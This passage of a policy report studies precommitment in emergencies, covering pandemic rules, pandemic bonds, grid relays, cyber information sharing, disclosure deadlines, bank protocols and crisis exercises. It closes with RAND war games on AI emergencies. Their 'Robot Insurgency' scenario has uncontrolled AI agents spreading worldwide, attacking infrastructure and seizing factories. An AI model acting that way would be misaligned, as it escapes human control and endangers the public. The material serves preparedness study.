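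Compliance has been poor. Roughly a quarter of states imposed travel or trade measures against WHO's advice during the 2009 influenza pandemic, and between a quarter and a third did so during the West African Ebola epidemic. In April 2020 the UN's tourism agency found that every destination it tracked had introduced travel restrictions because of COVID-19. A state may exceed WHO's advice if it can justify doing so, so a measure that went beyond the advice was not necessarily a violation. WHO had also become less opposed to restrictions by April 2020. But few of the governments that imposed these measures gave WHO the justification that the Regulations require.

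During the 2026 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, WHO again advised against border closures, arguing that they would push travellers to unmonitored informal crossings, according to Business Today's *Why WHO has declared the Ebola outbreak in DR Congo and Uganda* (2026). The day after WHO's declaration, the United States announced restrictions on visitors from those two countries and South Sudan, as Scientific American's *U.S. bans travel from three African countries as Ebola outbreak spreads* (2026) reported. South Sudan had no confirmed cases at the time. Canada suspended immigration documents for residents of the same three countries for 90 days, citing the football World Cup. Neighbouring Rwanda barred foreigners who had recently been in the Congo. WHO's chief warned that such measures could discourage honest reporting, according to Anadolu Agency's *World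 Health Organisation chief warns countries against travel restrictions due to Ebola* (2026).

Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026) argues that blanket bans of this kind fit badly with Article 43 because they depend on nationality or residence instead of a person's exposure to the disease. EPIcx Lab, a research group that models epidemics, concludes that in most settings travel restrictions only delay the spread, but that a country can use the delay to prepare. A government that answers only to its own voters may therefore still gain from a ban. But if every government reasons this way, the next country with an outbreak will have less reason to report it, and all of them will get their warnings later. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Article 43 does not require governments to post a bond that would change the payoffs.

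### Vaccines and money promised in advance

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of the H5N1 influenza virus. Its government complained that companies used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members settled the dispute in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, under which countries send samples to WHO's laboratories and manufacturers must sign contracts before using them. In these contracts, vaccine makers typically promise WHO about a tenth of their production in a pandemic, as donations or at affordable prices. Industry also pays about $28 million a year towards preparedness.

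Companies sign the contracts before a pandemic, when committing requires little sacrifice. In 2009, WHO had to ask for donated vaccine after the influenza pandemic had begun, and many of the 78 million doses it eventually delivered to 77 countries arrived after the worst had passed. With the contracts in place, WHO would already have commitments from companies when the next pandemic began.

But there has been no influenza pandemic since 2011, so these commitments are untested, and they don't cover other diseases. They may also fail to bind the most important party, the manufacturer's government, which can stop doses from leaving the country. India restricted vaccine exports during its own wave of COVID-19 in 2021, which left COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines, far short of the supplies it expected.

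In 2017 the World Bank tried to precommit money by selling $320 million of pandemic bonds. Together with related contracts, the bonds provided $425 million of insurance for the poorest countries. Investors received high interest, most of it paid by donor governments. If an outbreak met certain conditions, investors would lose some or all of their money, and the Bank would send what they lost to affected countries.

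Investors needed conditions that nobody could manipulate, so the terms relied on published counts. For a coronavirus, payment required at least 250 deaths, including at least 20 in a second country, a wait of twelve weeks from the start of the outbreak, and a case count that was still growing. An independent firm confirmed in April 2020 that COVID-19 had met the terms. The bonds and contracts then released about $196 million for 64 countries, by which time the world had more than two million confirmed cases.

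An Ebola epidemic in the Congo killed more than 2,200 people between 2018 and 2020, but the bonds paid out nothing because no second country had enough deaths to trigger a payment. The same terms would also have prevented a payment on 1 June 2026, when Uganda had confirmed only one death.

Defenders could fairly reply that the bonds worked as the contract specified, and that investors would have demanded even higher interest for an earlier trigger. The mistake was to tie payment to how severe an epidemic had become, because money is most useful before it becomes severe. The World Bank abandoned plans for a second issue.

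Discretionary funding is faster but usually smaller. Within days of the 2026 declaration, WHO's Director-General had approved $3.9 million from an emergency fund whose payouts don't depend on a death count. Donors pledged far more, but Africa's public health agency complained that the pledges shrank from $500 million to $290 million within a week, according to Think Global Health. A fund could combine the two approaches by making a small payment when an outbreak is first suspected and larger ones as evidence accumulates, so that a false alarm would waste little money.

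### Did the best-prepared countries do better?

In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on preparedness. The United States came first and Britain second. Both had also rehearsed an influenza pandemic, in the exercises Crimson Contagion and Cygnus respectively. Both then suffered far more deaths from COVID-19 than many countries with lower scores, and some early studies found that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths.

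Those comparisons were misleading because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, with older populations and better records of causes of death. A study of 177 countries, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, adjusted for age and other factors and still found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and infection or fatality rates. Trust in government and in other people predicted infections better than the scores did.

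In 2023, a group of researchers that included some of the index's creators replied. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, which include those that poor countries never attributed to the virus. After adjusting for age, they found that countries with higher scores did have lower mortality, although the United States remained a striking exception. They had an interest in the result, but excess deaths are the better measure of how many people the pandemic killed.

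Even on the favourable reading, the scores are a poor guide to how well any one country will handle a pandemic, because they measure laboratories, plans and laws, which a government can have and fail to use. The same concern applies to judging an AI developer by the quality of its published safety framework.

### The law since 2025

The 2024 amendments to the Regulations entered into force on 19 September 2025. They created a new top level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that needs a coordinated international response and is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing all three. This gives legal meaning to the kind of announcement that prompted governments to act in March 2020. WHO judged that the 2026 Ebola epidemic was not a pandemic emergency.

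The amendments also require each state to name an authority to coordinate its obligations, and they create a committee of states to help with implementation. The committee can advise and encourage, but it cannot penalise a state that hides an outbreak or closes its borders without good reason. The United States and the European Union had wanted a body with more power to check compliance.

Eleven states initially rejected the amendments. Seven, including Germany, Brazil and Canada, did so because they first needed parliamentary approval. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States appear to have had political objections, mainly about sovereignty. The United States also left WHO in January 2026. Countries may therefore be following different versions of the rules during an emergency.

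WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It would extend the bargain behind the influenza framework to other dangerous pathogens. According to Gazeta News' *Pandemias* (2026), countries would quickly share samples and genetic data, and participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produced during a pandemic. WHO would distribute them based on risk and need.

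States have not finished the annex that is meant to contain the details, and Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) notes that no country can ratify the agreement until they do. They missed the original deadline of May 2026. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the Third World Network, a group that campaigns for developing countries, reports that in September they had still not agreed on which pathogens the system would cover, what a country must do when it finds one, which laboratories and databases would take part, or to whom the system's advisers would report.

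Countries and companies both have reason to hold out. Once a country shares a virus's genetic sequence, it loses its bargaining power, because anyone with a copy can start work on a vaccine. Companies are reluctant to promise a fifth of their output before they know which products the promise will cover. Two more weeks of talks in November ended without a final text, and governments recommitted to finishing by May 2027, as WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced. Until they finish, the only standing contracts of this kind cover influenza.

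## Case history: electricity grids, cybersecurity and other critical infrastructure

A power grid can collapse in minutes, which leaves no time to meet and agree on a response, whereas a health ministry has days to report an outbreak. Grid operators therefore leave part of their emergency plan to automatic switches, so nobody has to decide at the last moment whether to carry out what was agreed.

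### Cutting off customers to save the grid

All the large generators on a grid turn in step. Their speed sets the frequency of the current, which should be 60 hertz (cycles per second) in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the generators supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Running too slowly can damage a generator, so its owner fits a switch that disconnects it if the frequency drops too far. But each disconnection makes the shortage worse, and soon the whole grid can shut down, after which restarting it can take weeks.

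To prevent this, local power companies install relays that cut off whole neighbourhoods when the grid's frequency falls to set levels, which is called automatic load shedding. In 2021 the rules in Texas required relays to disconnect 5 per cent of demand at 59.3 hertz, another 10 per cent at 58.9 and another 10 per cent at 58.5. If customers were drawing 60,000 megawatts (MW), the relays would cut off 3,000 MW at the first step and a total of 15,000 MW by the third. Some large factories also accept payment to lose power earlier, at 59.7 hertz.

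Frequency is almost the same everywhere on a grid, so relays hundreds of kilometres apart respond to the same trigger without exchanging a message. A company also cannot decide during the emergency to keep its own customers supplied and leave its neighbours to cut off theirs, as Lowford's manager might.

Texas came close to needing the relays on 15 February 2021, when extreme cold shut down power plants just as people turned up their heating. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, began ordering local companies to cut off customers at 1.20 a.m. (S&P Global, 2021). Plants kept failing, and the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. If it had stayed below that level for nine minutes, more generators would have disconnected. ERCOT had already cut 2,000 MW. It now ordered cuts of another 3,000 MW and then 3,500 MW, according to Community Impact's *ERCOT* (2021). The frequency reached a low of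 59.302 hertz and climbed back above 59.4 after four minutes and 23 seconds.

T&D World's *When Minutes Are Critical* credits automatic relays with cutting about 6,500 MW of load in those minutes. This is probably a mistake, because 6,500 MW is the total of the operators' last two orders, and the frequency stopped falling just above the level at which the first relays act. Operators following an agreed procedure seem to have saved the grid, and nobody knows whether the relays alone would have been enough.

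The cuts in Texas eventually reached 20,000 MW, according to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) summary *Final Report on February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations*. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by FERC and NERC, which writes reliability standards for the grid, reports that more than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, and at least 210 people died. Local companies had meant to rotate the cuts so that no district went without power for long. But they had to spare lines serving hospitals and lines with automatic relays that the grid might still need, which often left too few to rotate. Some cuts also stopped equipment that supplied gas to power stations, because many gas companies had never asked for protected status. The plan kept the grid running through the first night but did not share the hardship fairly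 over the following days.

### A failure the relays could not stop

On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost all their power in about 90 seconds. Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, according to Digital Substation, and operators needed 16 hours to restore supply in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

This time the trouble began with voltage, which is roughly the electrical equivalent of water pressure. When voltage rises too high, power plants disconnect to protect their equipment. But a plant may have been helping to hold the voltage down, so losing it can push the voltage up for the plants that remain. As Spain lost generation, the frequency fell, and relays in both countries began cutting off customers. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that these defences could not stop the collapse because excessive voltage was driving it. Cutting off customers can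 even raise the voltage further, since lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltage.

A panel of 49 experts, chaired by specialists from two grid operators unaffected by the blackout, published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors, including gaps in voltage control and differences in how operators regulated voltage. Digital Substation interprets the report as describing a failure to manage voltage rather than a fault in any one technology, although some commentators had blamed Spain's dependence on renewable energy.

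Each plant that disconnected did so under a rule meant to protect it, and the relays operated under a rule meant to protect the grid, but nobody had made sure that the rules would work together. Mengesha has a similar worry about AI developers' safety frameworks, which treat one type of hazard at a time. Other automatic switches limited the damage by separating Spain from France within seconds, which helped keep the rest of Europe supplied. France and Morocco later sent power to help restart the Spanish grid.

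### From voluntary standards to fines

The blackout of 14 August 2003 left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It began in Ohio, where FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees that the company had let grow too tall. A software fault had disabled the alarms in its control room, and the operators did not understand what callers from neighbouring companies were telling them. A joint US and Canadian task force concluded that FirstEnergy could probably have prevented the wider collapse by cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron. The operators had the authority to do this but did not know they needed to.

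FirstEnergy had broken several of NERC's standards, but it faced no fine because the standards were voluntary. Utilities had founded NERC in 1968, after an earlier blackout, and relied on peer pressure to make one another comply. Getting utilities to comply this way became harder in the 1990s, when many of them began to compete. NERC was asking Congress for enforceable rules years before the 2003 blackout.

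Congress authorized mandatory reliability standards in 2005, and the first 83 took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. Industry experts still draft the standards and vote on them, but the federal commission must approve them and can order NERC to write new ones. Reilly wanted a similar arrangement for oil drilling, with a regulator backing an industry body.

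No North American blackout since 2003 has been as large as that year's, but blackouts of that size are too rare to show whether the fines are responsible. Cold weather provides better evidence of what happens without enforcement. A freeze in February 2011 knocked out 14,702 MW of generation in Texas and neighbouring states, and federal investigators recommended that plants protect their equipment. NERC responded with guidance instead of an enforceable standard. In a 2021 freeze, the corresponding loss was 65,622 MW. The second storm was more severe, so the figures don't measure how many owners ignored the guidance, but they show that voluntary guidance had not solved the problem. Regulators could fine companies throughout this period, but they had no mandatory cold-weather standard to enforce until 2023, twelve years after the 2011 freeze.

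### Crews and transformers promised in advance

Utilities also prepare to help one another repair the damage. Under a typical American mutual aid agreement, a company hit by a storm asks its regional group for crews, and members with crews to spare send them. The company that asked pays the crews' wages, travel and equipment costs. The companies settle pay, insurance and liability beforehand, so they don't have to negotiate while power lines are down. After Hurricane Sandy cut off more than eight million homes and businesses in 2012, regional groups sought the same crews, and the industry set up a national procedure for sharing them out.

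Companies are normally free to keep their crews at home. The system still works well because storms seldom hit every region at once and most utilities have local monopolies, so helping a neighbour doesn't help a rival. Each company also expects to need help some day, which makes this a repeated game, like Schelling's small alternating payments.

A party that doubts it can pay might not use a mutual aid agreement. Hurricane Maria destroyed much of Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017. The island's bankrupt public utility hired a small private contractor and waited almost six weeks before asking mainland utilities for mutual aid.

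Sharing spare equipment requires a stronger promise, because a company that gives up its only spare transformer may wait a year or more for another. Since 2006, members of an industry programme have had a binding obligation to keep a certain number of large transformers and sell them to a member that loses a substation. The obligation to sell applies only after a terrorist attack for which the president declares an emergency. This narrow trigger made it easier for companies to sign, but they could refuse to sell after a hurricane that did the same damage.

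### Sharing warnings of cyberattacks

A company that finds an intruder in its computers may be the only one that knows, and other companies using the same software need its warning. Information sharing and analysis centres collect such warnings within an industry and pass them on. President Clinton called for these centres in a 1998 directive, and American banks opened one the following year. Others now serve electricity, water and health care. The health sector's centre, Health-ISAC, belongs to a European council that links centres across industries (Health-ISAC, 2026).

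Suppose a bank finds malicious software in an email. It sends its centre the sender's address and a digital fingerprint of the attachment. The centre's staff remove the bank's name, check the warning and send it to the other members, who can then block the same attack. A colour label shows how widely members may share the warning. The centres also help members practise between attacks. The electricity centre, for example, runs an exercise called GridEx.

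A warning mostly benefits others, like the standby team in Mengesha's argument, and the company that sends it may fear being sued or accused of colluding with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 therefore protects companies that share signs of a threat with one another or with the government. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) explains that this protection covers antitrust law.

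Legal protection does not guarantee that companies will share much. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that the number of warnings passing through the government's automated system fell by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, even though the law was in force throughout. The fall was largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. The number of warnings is also a crude measure, since one timely warning can be more useful than many stale ones, and nobody has a reliable count of the attacks that sharing has prevented.

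### Publishing a flaw on a fixed day

A researcher who finds a security flaw in a product can publish it immediately, but this alerts attackers as well as customers. If she tells only the company, the company may take months to write a patch, the code that corrects the flaw. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, she tells the company privately and commits to publish after a fixed period, whether or not a patch is ready. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adopted a period of 45 days in 2000. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has used 90 days since 2014.

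The commitment is hard to believe for the reason Kydland and Prescott gave. On day 90, publishing a flaw that has no patch may endanger the public, so a company might expect the finder to relent. In January 2015, Microsoft asked Project Zero to wait two more days for a scheduled Windows patch. Google published on schedule, and Microsoft complained that its customers would suffer. A month later, Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies that have a patch on the way. This escape clause is too narrow for a company to postpone publication indefinitely.

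Publishing flaws does seem to make companies fix them faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) analysed how quickly software makers patched flaws reported to CERT/CC and found that disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Project Zero's figures suggest that the deadline matters too. Of 346 fixed flaws that it had reported between 2019 and 2021, companies patched 84 per cent within 90 days, another 10 per cent during the grace period and 5 per cent later. Microsoft fixed 76 per cent within 90 days and 19 per cent during the grace period, which suggests that it often worked to the deadline. The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 in 2021. But Project Zero gave every company a deadline, so its figures cannot show how fast they would have worked without one.

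A patch protects customers only once they install it. In an earlier study, Arora and colleagues found that attacks jumped when a company patched a previously secret flaw, probably because attackers could use the patch to find the flaw. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) therefore also sets deadlines for installing patches. It lists flaws that attackers are already using, and federal civilian agencies must fix each one by its deadline, often within three weeks.

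The security company Bitsight reported in 2024 that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix the flaws on CISA's list and 621 days to fix others. Some of that difference must be due to the danger of the listed flaws rather than the deadlines. Bitsight also found that organisations missed CISA's deadlines more often than they met them, but that federal agencies, which must follow the deadlines, did better than the rest. Agencies differ from companies in other ways, but the result fits Han and colleagues' model, in which commitments work better when backed by a penalty.

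### Banks that agreed to wait

In finance, the largest banks have promised to hold back from terminating derivatives during an emergency. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, and they usually let one side terminate if the other fails. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, its trading partners terminated most of its hundreds of thousands of derivatives, which destroyed value and spread the panic.

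Suppose a failing bank owes each of its trading partners 100. If they all wait, a healthy bank takes over the contracts and each partner gets 100. A partner that terminates immediately gets 90, and one that waits while the others terminate gets 40. Waiting has the higher expected payoff only if a partner is over 83 per cent confident that the others will wait too. This is an assurance game, and one rumour could be enough to make the partners rush to terminate.

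Many countries had laws that suspended these termination rights for a day or two while regulators moved the contracts to a sound bank. But a court in New York or London might not apply another country's suspension to a contract governed by its own law. In November 2014, 18 of the world's largest banks closed this gap by signing a protocol written by the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), a trade body. Each agreed to respect suspensions under the laws of the others' home countries, as long as the failing bank, or whoever took over its contracts, kept making payments. By signing, a bank changed its existing contracts with all the other signatories, so the banks did not have to renegotiate thousands of agreements pair by pair.

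The banks signed under pressure from regulators, before any of them knew which bank would fail first. Many investment funds refused to join. Their managers argued that they could not voluntarily give up rights that protected their clients. In 2017 US regulators therefore required the largest banks to include the suspension in their contracts with most customers, so a fund that wanted to trade with them had to accept it.

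The protocol has not been tested by the failure of a giant bank. Credit Suisse, one of the original 18 banks, came close to collapse in March 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to buy it instead of using the procedure that would have suspended termination rights.

### Closing the meeting places

The Cyber Safety Review Board brought officials and company experts together to investigate serious hacks. President Biden's administration set it up in 2022, modelling it loosely on the board that investigates air crashes. In 2024 it concluded that Microsoft could have prevented an intrusion into US officials' email, and criticised the company's security culture. It was examining a Chinese intrusion into American telephone networks in January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that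 a memo gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources". The department also dismissed the members of its other advisory boards, including one on AI safety and security, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

In May 2025, senators sent a letter asking the department to re-establish the board (Senator Warner's office, 2025). That September, Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, still described its future as undecided and suggested that the administration could improve on the original design. One weakness was that the board could not compel companies to give evidence. Congress created the air crash investigators by law, but the cyber board rested on an executive order, so the government could dismiss all its members without asking Congress.

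In March 2025 the department also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which since 2006 had let officials and infrastructure operators discuss sensitive weaknesses in private. The permanent channels that Mengesha takes as a model for AI did much of their work through this council. The administration argued that the council was too inflexible for modern threats. Industry representatives said that some sectors then stopped discussing certain sensitive matters with the government, according to Smart Cities Dive.

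A replacement, ANCHOR-CI, began in July 2026 after a gap of almost sixteen months. It has councils for individual industries, for cross-industry problems and for regions. CISA appoints the members, and key meetings are exempt from public transparency laws, according to CyberScoop. Smart Cities Dive reports that ANCHOR-CI lacks the old council's liability protections and will end after two years unless the government renews it. The founding notice also left out many of the rules on membership, meetings and records, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. Meanwhile, companies have expanded their own forum, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure. It has nearly 50 member companies in six sectors, according to T&D World's *Cross-Industry Response*. Members can compare weaknesses and plans without waiting for the federal government, but they lack a government's emergency powers.

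The 2015 information-sharing law shows that an act of Congress can lapse too. It expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. It was out of force during that autumn's government shutdown and again in early 2026 (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026). A long extension has support in both parties, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it. He wants the law to forbid officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech.

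As of 5 December 2026, the law was due to expire on 11 December. The House of Representatives had passed a defence bill that would extend it through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate had not agreed. Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26* reports that one congressman expected another stopgap budget to run into March, which could also extend the law, as earlier ones did. Industry groups warn that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software flaws in response to AI.

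The damage so far is hard to measure. Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from joining, and he had noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he blamed on cuts to staff and funding. Established partners may have kept sharing out of habit through two short lapses. They might act differently if the protection disappeared for good, or in a crisis that forced them to share something embarrassing.

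Security teams identify software flaws by numbers from a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone knows which flaw a warning concerns. The catalogue depended on one federal contract, and in April 2025 its funding came within hours of running out before CISA extended the contract. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to write CISA's role in the catalogue into law.

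### A reporting duty that has not begun

In March 2022 Congress ordered CISA to require critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks. Under CISA's proposed 2024 rule, a company would have 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report paying a ransom. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The 72 hours would start when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, so, as with outbreaks, a company that detects an incident late would not miss the deadline as a result.

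Congress also tried to reduce the risk of reporting an incident honestly and increase the risk of staying silent, the two incentives in the earlier outbreak example. Regulators generally may not use a company's report to punish it for the incident, and CISA can demand information from a company that it suspects of staying silent.

None of this applies yet. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for a final rule, then its own targets of May and September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still pending on 10 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress passed the law. Some industries, including banking and electricity, already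 have reporting rules, but many of the 316,000 organisations can still decide whether to tell the federal government about an attack.

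## Exercises and simulated crises

Years can pass before a real emergency tests a plan, so organisations rehearse. In a tabletop exercise, decision-makers talk through their responses to an invented crisis. In a full-scale exercise, crews and equipment move as they would in a real emergency. In a functional exercise, which falls between the two, staff go to their control rooms and make real calls, but nobody treats a patient or repairs a power line.

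Each form of exercise finds different faults. A tabletop exercise might show Upton and Lowford that each manager expected the other's engineer to open the pipe between their waterworks, but they would need a full-scale exercise to learn that the valve had rusted shut. Because discussions take few resources, organisers often begin with them. Slides from the City of Chicago (2019) show that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did this for its exercise Crimson Contagion. It held an internal tabletop in January 2019, another with Chicago and Illinois in April and a federal seminar in May, before a four-day functional exercise in August.

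### Two rehearsals for an influenza pandemic

In the Crimson Contagion exercise, tourists spread a new influenza virus from China, and 110 million Americans fell ill. Officials from more than a dozen federal agencies, several states and hospitals took part, according to HuffPost. A draft report from October 2019, which *The New York Times* later published, described confusion over which federal agency was in charge and what information to pass on. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists legal authority and funding first among its findings.

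HHS finished that report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case of COVID-19. HuffPost, citing the *Times*, reported that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons. No government could have rewritten its laws and refilled its stockpiles in five months, but deciding who is in charge takes less time. That question was still causing trouble in March 2020, when the White House moved coordination of the response from HHS to the federal disaster agency, FEMA. *After-Action Findings and COVID-19 Response Revealed Opportunities to Strengthen Preparedness* (2021), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that federal agencies had already written a range of joint plans for major biological incidents.

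Britain rehearsed for a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016, in Exercise Cygnus, and had more than three years to act on the results before Covid-19 arrived. More than 950 people took part over three days, according to the UK government's *Annex A* (2020). They came from the health department and 12 other departments, the health services, local public services and several prisons. The exercise began in the seventh week of the imagined pandemic, when a vaccine had been ordered but not delivered.

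Public Health England, which ran the exercise, judged in its report (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023) that the country's command structures were sound but its plans, policies and capability were not sufficient. According to BreakingNews.ie (2020), the agency found a lack of joint tactical plans and doubted that social care could provide the support needed in a serious outbreak. The government kept the report secret until *The Guardian* obtained a copy in May 2020, and the Inquiry later published it as evidence.

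That October the government said it had accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on each, according to Parallel Parliament (2020), a site that republishes parliamentary records. The inquiry heard in 2023 that officials had completed only eight of them when COVID-19 arrived. Both statements can be true, because a department can count setting up a working group as acting on a recommendation. The board responsible for the work did not meet for a year from November 2018, while the government prepared to leave the European Union without a deal.

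One completed item, a Pandemic Influenza Bill drafted by officials, did prove useful in 2020, when it gave ministers a starting point for emergency legislation. But a draft bill costs little to write and keep, unlike spare capacity in social care, which needs funding every year.

Even full compliance would have left a large gap, because the organisers did not design Cygnus to consider diseases other than influenza, or ways to prevent a virus from spreading widely. A smaller exercise earlier in 2016, called Alice, had rehearsed an outbreak of the coronavirus disease MERS and raised the need for quarantine and contact tracing. Its lessons had little influence on the national plan, which was written for influenza.

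### Exercises on a schedule

North American electricity companies rehearse an attack on the grid every two years in GridEx. For two days, staff at each company work through the same scenario from their own sites. Chief executives and senior officials then hold a tabletop exercise on the decisions that only they can make. The 2023 round had more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. More than 370 organisations took part in November 2025 (American Public Power Association, 2025). The 2025 scenario included drones, military threats and a sporting event, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

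The executives in the 2023 round recommended better ways to keep voice and data links working, and to run energy markets during a long disruption. Daily Energy Insider reported that they met again the following March to agree on the recommendations, that the industry's information-sharing centre was writing an action plan, and that several companies had already begun making changes. The 2015 exercise had a more lasting result, an industry programme through which utilities lend one another cybersecurity experts, much as they lend repair crews after a storm.

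A regular schedule helps because the same people will soon meet again and can ask what happened to the last recommendations. But companies choose whether to take part in GridEx and whether to follow its advice, and higher attendance does not show that the grid has become safer.

The International Atomic Energy Agency holds its largest exercise, ConvEx-3, every three to five years to test the two nuclear treaties on notification and assistance. In June 2025, more than 75 countries and 10 international organisations spent 36 hours responding to a simulated accident at the Cernavodă plant in Romania, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

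Countries far from the accident also had to choose their responses, and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) had to survey and report them. Differences between governments' measures matter in a real accident. In March 2011 the United States told its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away from Fukushima Daiichi, while Japan had ordered people to leave an area with a radius of 20 kilometres, which left residents between the two lines wondering whom to believe. An exercise can reveal such a disagreement in advance, but the NEA cannot order governments to settle it.

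American nuclear plants face a stricter test. Federal evaluators grade a large exercise at each plant every two years, with local authorities taking part. If FEMA finds a fault serious enough to endanger the public, local officials normally have 120 days to correct it and show that the fix works, which may mean repeating that part of the exercise. If the area around a plant cannot pass, the plant could eventually lose its licence.

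### Whether exercises improve performance

Researchers have little evidence that rehearsing improves the response to a real emergency. In 2004, Edbert Hsu and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of disaster training for hospital staff. Most of the studies examined drills, which helped staff learn procedures and exposed problems in areas such as communication and triage. But the studies were too weak and too varied to support firm conclusions about which training works. In 2017, Elena Skryabina and colleagues reviewed research on health emergency exercises more broadly and found that much of it relied on participants' own reports of their knowledge and confidence.

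Participants' confidence after an exercise is a poor measure of their performance. People who have just spent a day on an exercise tend to rate it as useful, and an easy scenario may leave them more confident than a realistic one. The number of problems found is also a poor measure, because a rise from five to fifteen may mean that the organisation has got worse or that the organisers have become better at finding them. Reports are hard to compare as well. According to the National Academies, the United States has no standard approach to reviewing an exercise or documenting the findings, and fear of liability discourages frank reports.

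Real emergencies also provide evidence, but it is hard to interpret. Every wounded person who reached a hospital after the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing survived, and officials credited years of joint drills. But Boston also had several major trauma centres within a few kilometres, and doctors were already working in a medical tent near the finish line, so nobody can say how many lives the drills saved.

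Manchester is a clearer example of a warning that did not help. In May 2016, emergency services there rehearsed a terrorist attack on a shopping centre. The police officer running the initial response was overwhelmed, and communication with the other services broke down. A year later, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena. The officer in the same role was again overwhelmed, and the fire service took more than two hours to reach the scene. A public inquiry criticised the police for failing to fix a problem that their exercise had exposed.

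A health ministry could run a better study by randomly choosing half of its hospitals to hold an exercise this year, then telephoning all of them one night with a simulated alert and timing how long each takes to assemble a team. This would measure what staff do when they do not expect a test, although it could not reproduce the fear and confusion of a real disaster.

### Rehearsing AI emergencies

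The most detailed published accounts of AI exercises come from RAND, a research organisation that has run war games since the Cold War. Its "Day After" games last two hours and need no preparation. Players act as the president's senior security advisers, receive a briefing on a crisis, discuss what to recommend, and then learn how the crisis has changed, usually for the worse. RAND's Girven counted 52 games in about a year, based on nine scenarios.

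*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. A cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

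The players' first difficulty was that the possible culprits called for incompatible responses. They wanted to prepare for a military move around Taiwan if China had attacked, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if an AI agent was acting alone. They found some steps that made sense either way, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

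Shutting down the dangerous machines was even harder. The players did not know which systems were most at risk, whether the government could switch them off selectively, or how to arrange this with the companies that made and operated them, some of which would be abroad. Players also wanted a channel to Beijing that was already in place. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised the telephones and networks needed for coordination. Two groups discussed whether to encourage citizens to destroy suspect machines themselves, but neither reached agreement.

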